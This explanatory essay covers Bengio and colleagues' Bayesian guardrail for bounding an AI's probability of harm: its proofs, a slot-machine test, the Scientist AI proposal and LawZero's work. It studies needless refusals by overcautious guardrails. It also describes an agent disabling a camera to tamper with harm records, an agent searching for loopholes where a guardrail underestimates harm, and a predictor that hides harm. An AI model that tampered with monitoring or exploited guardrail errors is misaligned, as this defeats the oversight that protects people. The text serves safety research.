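In an ordinary POMDP, the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the state. A designer who is unsure of the transition probabilities can write down several theories of them and add a label to the hidden state that records which theory is correct. The agent never sees the label, but it can keep a belief over theories just as it does over states. The machine with a possible hidden fault was a small case of this, with one theory for each condition of the machine. Uncertainty between theories is therefore a form of partial observability, and it remains even if the agent's sensors are perfect.

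Suppose a guardrail gives 95% credence to a theory in which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 5% to a theory in which the chance is 50%. The average chance of harm is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.5, or about 2.6%, so a guardrail that uses the average and has a 3% limit accepts the action. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate among the theories that remain plausible gets 50% and rejects it.

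If the credences are sound, averaging gives the right long-run rate of harm, about 2.6% across many unrelated decisions like this one. But 96% of that harm would come from cases where the alarming theory is true. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, a vote may approve a dangerous action. Always following the most worried member would prevent this, but some theories are much less plausible than others, so the guardrail needs a rule for which ones to ignore.

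### The bound for independent data

The simpler rule multiplies each theory's present probability by the probability of harm under that theory, and uses the theory with the largest product:

$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_{\tau}\;P(\tau\mid D)\,P(H=1\mid x,\tau,D)$$

Here $\tau$ is a theory, $D$ the data so far, $H=1$ means harm, and $x$ is the situation together with the proposed action. In the example, the products are 0.00095 for the mild theory and 0.025 for the alarming one, so the guardrail's estimate is 50%. The mild theory would have the larger product only if credence in the alarming one fell below about 0.2%.

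Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this estimate is at least as high as the probability of harm under the true theory. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories form a list with no duplicates, and, most importantly, that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero.

The proof starts from a 1949 theorem of Doob's, which implies that the probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate, so it eventually exceeds the probability of any rival. From then on, a rival can have a larger product only if it assigns harm a higher probability than the true theory does. For example, if the true theory has a probability of 0.9 and assigns harm a probability of 10%, its product is 0.09. A rival with the remaining 0.1 can exceed that only if it assigns harm a probability above 90%.

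The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and before that point the rule can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose the true theory has a probability of 1% and gives a 50% chance of harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 99% and gives a 1% chance of harm. The rule selects the rival because its probability multiplied by its chance of harm is 0.0099, compared with 0.005 for the true theory. The guardrail then estimates the risk at 1% when it is actually 50%.

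How long this lasts depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. If the mild theory is true and the system can observe whether harm occurs, each trial roughly doubles the odds against the alarming theory. If the two probabilities of harm are instead 0.1% and 0.2%, doubling the odds takes about 2,300 trials on average. A guardrail that rejects the action also blocks these trials, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

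### The bound for dependent data

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. Without independence, the probability of the true theory may not approach 1, so Bengio and colleagues use a shortlist. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory on the shortlist. In the example, the guardrail rejects the action when α = 0.01, because the alarming theory stays on the shortlist, and accepts it when α = 0.1, because that theory is dropped.

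The designer also chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate never falls below the true probability of harm for any action.

The guarantee holds because data from the true theory rarely lower that theory's probability by much. On average, 1 divided by this probability does not rise as data arrive. For example, suppose the true theory and a rival each have a probability of 0.5, so the number is 2. The next reading is high with probability 0.9 under the true theory and 0.5 under the rival. A high reading lowers the number to about 1.56 and a low one raises it to 6, so its average under the true theory is 0.9 × 1.56 + 0.1 × 6 ≈ 2.

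By Ville's inequality, a positive number that doesn't rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The true theory's probability therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior. If α is below that level, the true theory has at least a 95% chance of always staying on the shortlist, and while it is there, the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

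This guarantee requires no minimum amount of data, but it can require a very small α. With a prior of 10% for the true theory and δ = 5%, α must be below 0.5%. With a prior of one in a million, α must be below one in 20 million, and the guardrail has to consider almost every theory that the data haven't ruled out. The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so choosing α also requires guessing the true theory's prior.

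### When the true theory is missing

In one of the paper's examples, a coin is fair, but the system considers only the theories that it is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails. Chance runs of heads and tails shift the system's belief back and forth forever, so it repeatedly becomes almost certain of one wrong theory and later of the other.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique, argues that checking whether the list contains the true theory amounts to the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. It adds that the guarantee has no approximately correct fallback if the true theory is missing. The second claim is slightly too strong, because Bengio and colleagues point out that with independent data the belief then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare harm,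 so the main objection stands.

One reply is to make the list as broad as possible. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, allow any theory that people can express in natural language, mathematics or computer code, with a prior that favours short descriptions. They still have to assume that the list includes a correct theory, but this is easier to believe of such a broad list. However, the correct theory's prior may be very small. If each extra bit of description halves the prior, a theory 1,000 bits long, or about 125 characters of text, has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a shortlist broad enough to guarantee its inclusion would exclude almost nothing.

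### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, and the agent can see which are on and which are off. A hidden list marks some features as valuable, and an arm's average reward is the number of its valuable features that are on. Actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by treating all of them as equally likely.

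If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold equals the average reward of a typical best arm, so an arm that good explodes on half of its pulls. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, which are also the most dangerous, much as a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with safety. The guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated risk of explosion is above a limit, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten. Episodes last at most 25 steps, and the results are averages over 10,000 episodes:

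| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true list | Almost none at strict limits, many at a 10% limit | Generally higher than with averaging |
| Averages over theories | None at strict limits, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true list |
| Shortlist, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early explosions reduce it |
| Shortlist, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it blocks almost every arm |
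| Largest product | Similar to the shortlist with a low α | Similar to the shortlist with a low α |

With middling values of α, the shortlist did about as well as averaging, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. This is weak support for the cautious rules, but the test suits averaging unusually well because the computer draws the hidden list from exactly the agent's prior. Caution should help more when the prior is wrong, which the experiment did not test.

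Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the shortlist's estimate was too high, using an agent that pulled arms at random. The theorem guarantees an overestimate in at least 1 − 1,024α of cases, so it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. At larger values, the actual frequency was well above the guaranteed minimum. But the overestimates came mostly from safer arms, where they matter least, and for arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate below 50%.

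A small α avoids that error but leads to needless refusals. Suppose exactly one of 100 actions is catastrophic and nobody knows which. There are 100 theories, one for each action that could be the catastrophic one, and each has 1% credence. With α = 0.01, all 100 theories are on the shortlist, so the guardrail rejects every action, although 99 are harmless. A guardrail that averages over the theories, with a 3% risk limit, accepts the first action at a risk of 1%. The risk of the next action rises slowly as the agent survives, but the guardrail accepts 67 actions before that risk passes 3%, and there is a 67% chance that one of them is catastrophic.

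Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems. They suggest that a mentor could show the agent harmless behaviour, which would let it do useful things without testing them itself.

### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) made the guardrail part of a larger proposal for a Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts events but has no goals of its own. It could check the actions of AI agents and the questions people ask another copy of itself. The proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, since a more capable agent might get around it.

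Bengio and colleagues (2026) set out the theory of the predictor at the centre of this system. The training data would separate statements such as "someone claimed that X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training would never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers. Separate code would use the predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it, and would block the answer if the difference is too large.

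This guardrail uses the predictor's own estimate, which approximates an average over theories, instead of searching for the most cautious plausible theory, so the 2024 bounds do not apply to it directly. It also measures the increase in the logarithm of the odds of harm, so a fixed threshold limits the factor by which the odds may increase. If withholding the answer leaves a 0.1% risk and releasing it raises the risk to the 2.6% of the earlier example, the odds rise about 27-fold, and a guardrail that allows at most a doubling would block the answer. If the risk is already 2% without the answer, the odds rise by only about 30%, and the same guardrail would release it.

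The comparison assumes that withholding is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where silence or inaction is risky need a separate analysis and a safe default action.

### Who defines harm

All versions of the guardrail require harm to be an event that either happens or doesn't. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues requires data with information about harm instead of a safety rule written by developers, and leaves the source of that data to future work. If an instruction is ambiguous, the belief can include several readings of it, and a cautious guardrail can reject an action that is harmful under at least one plausible reading.

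Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that people should define harm, because doing so is a value judgement. They concede that a definition that an AI system couldn't exploit would arguably solve the alignment problem, which is how to make such systems do what people intend. They reply that the definition need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis. This is reasonable if the concern is that the predictor might develop goals, but it doesn't help much if a capable agent is looking for harmful plans that the definition doesn't cover.

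A system that learns about harm from records faces a further problem. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when a camera records it. While the camera works, both make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. If the agent then disables the camera, the data favour the wrong theory. A shortlist with a small enough α will probably still contain both theories before this happens, so the guardrail can reject the first attempt if tampering counts as harm under the true theory. This is perhaps the best argument for the cautious rule, because a guardrail that averages, with a 3% limit, would allow the tampering if the true theory had only 2% credence and the other predicted no harm from it.

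### Computing the estimate and trusting it

In the bandit example, there were 1,024 theories, and a computer could update all their probabilities exactly. A complete theory of the world would be too large to handle this way. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network in advance to estimate the probabilities, and using partial theories, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. They note that finding the shortlist is much harder than estimating the probabilities.

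Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such estimates can approach the exact answer as computing power grows, so more computing power could make AI systems safer. In a forum post also called *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of his co-authors anticipates the objection that obtaining the oracle is the hard part, and agrees with it. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", which is less than a formal proof of safety.

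An estimate that is accurate on average may still be unsafe, because an agent can search for its errors. If a network wrongly clears one harmful plan in 1,000, an agent that tries 5,000 such plans has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. In the abstract of a seminar, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, Bengio asked whether training might create loopholes where the network underestimates harm.

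The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues addresses a narrower danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. It groups possible predictors by how well they score in training and proves that

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

where $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

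Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if its guardrail misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. One shared flaw, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, could cause all the errors.

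They expect $C$ to be small because training gives no reward for causing harm, but say that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Engineers could disprove a claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not confirm it. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or hostile queries, so it doesn't settle whether a capable agent could find a loophole.

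### Many small risks

Each of these guardrails checks one action or answer at a time. In the bandit, a 10% risk at every step would add up to a 93% risk over 25 steps, which explains why even the guardrail that had the true list allowed many explosions at that limit.

Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem in their 2026 paper. Their safety argument requires the ideal predictor's whole sequence of guarded answers to stay within an overall limit, and they state that checking each answer individually does not ensure this. A designer could divide the limit among the answers, as p-Sulu does among the steps of a route, or keep a running budget. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to future work. The task is harder than for p-Sulu because a vehicle's route has a known number of steps, while a guardrail for a widely used AI system might judge millions of answers with no fixed end.

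### What exists so far

The work continues at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal where Bengio is scientific director. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reported at LawZero's launch that the Scientist AI would run alongside AI agents and block actions it rated as too risky. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

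By late 2026, most of the published work was still theoretical. The 2026 paper gives requirements for sorting claims from facts but no finished algorithm. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the paper as a formal case that depends on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

The three papers on LawZero's research page are the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and an experimental study of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers in that study disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, the model could often identify the sentence. This may help researchers find out whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test a guardrail. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the core parts of the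 Scientist AI at scale. The three papers still report only one test of the cautious rules, which used the slot machine with ten arms.
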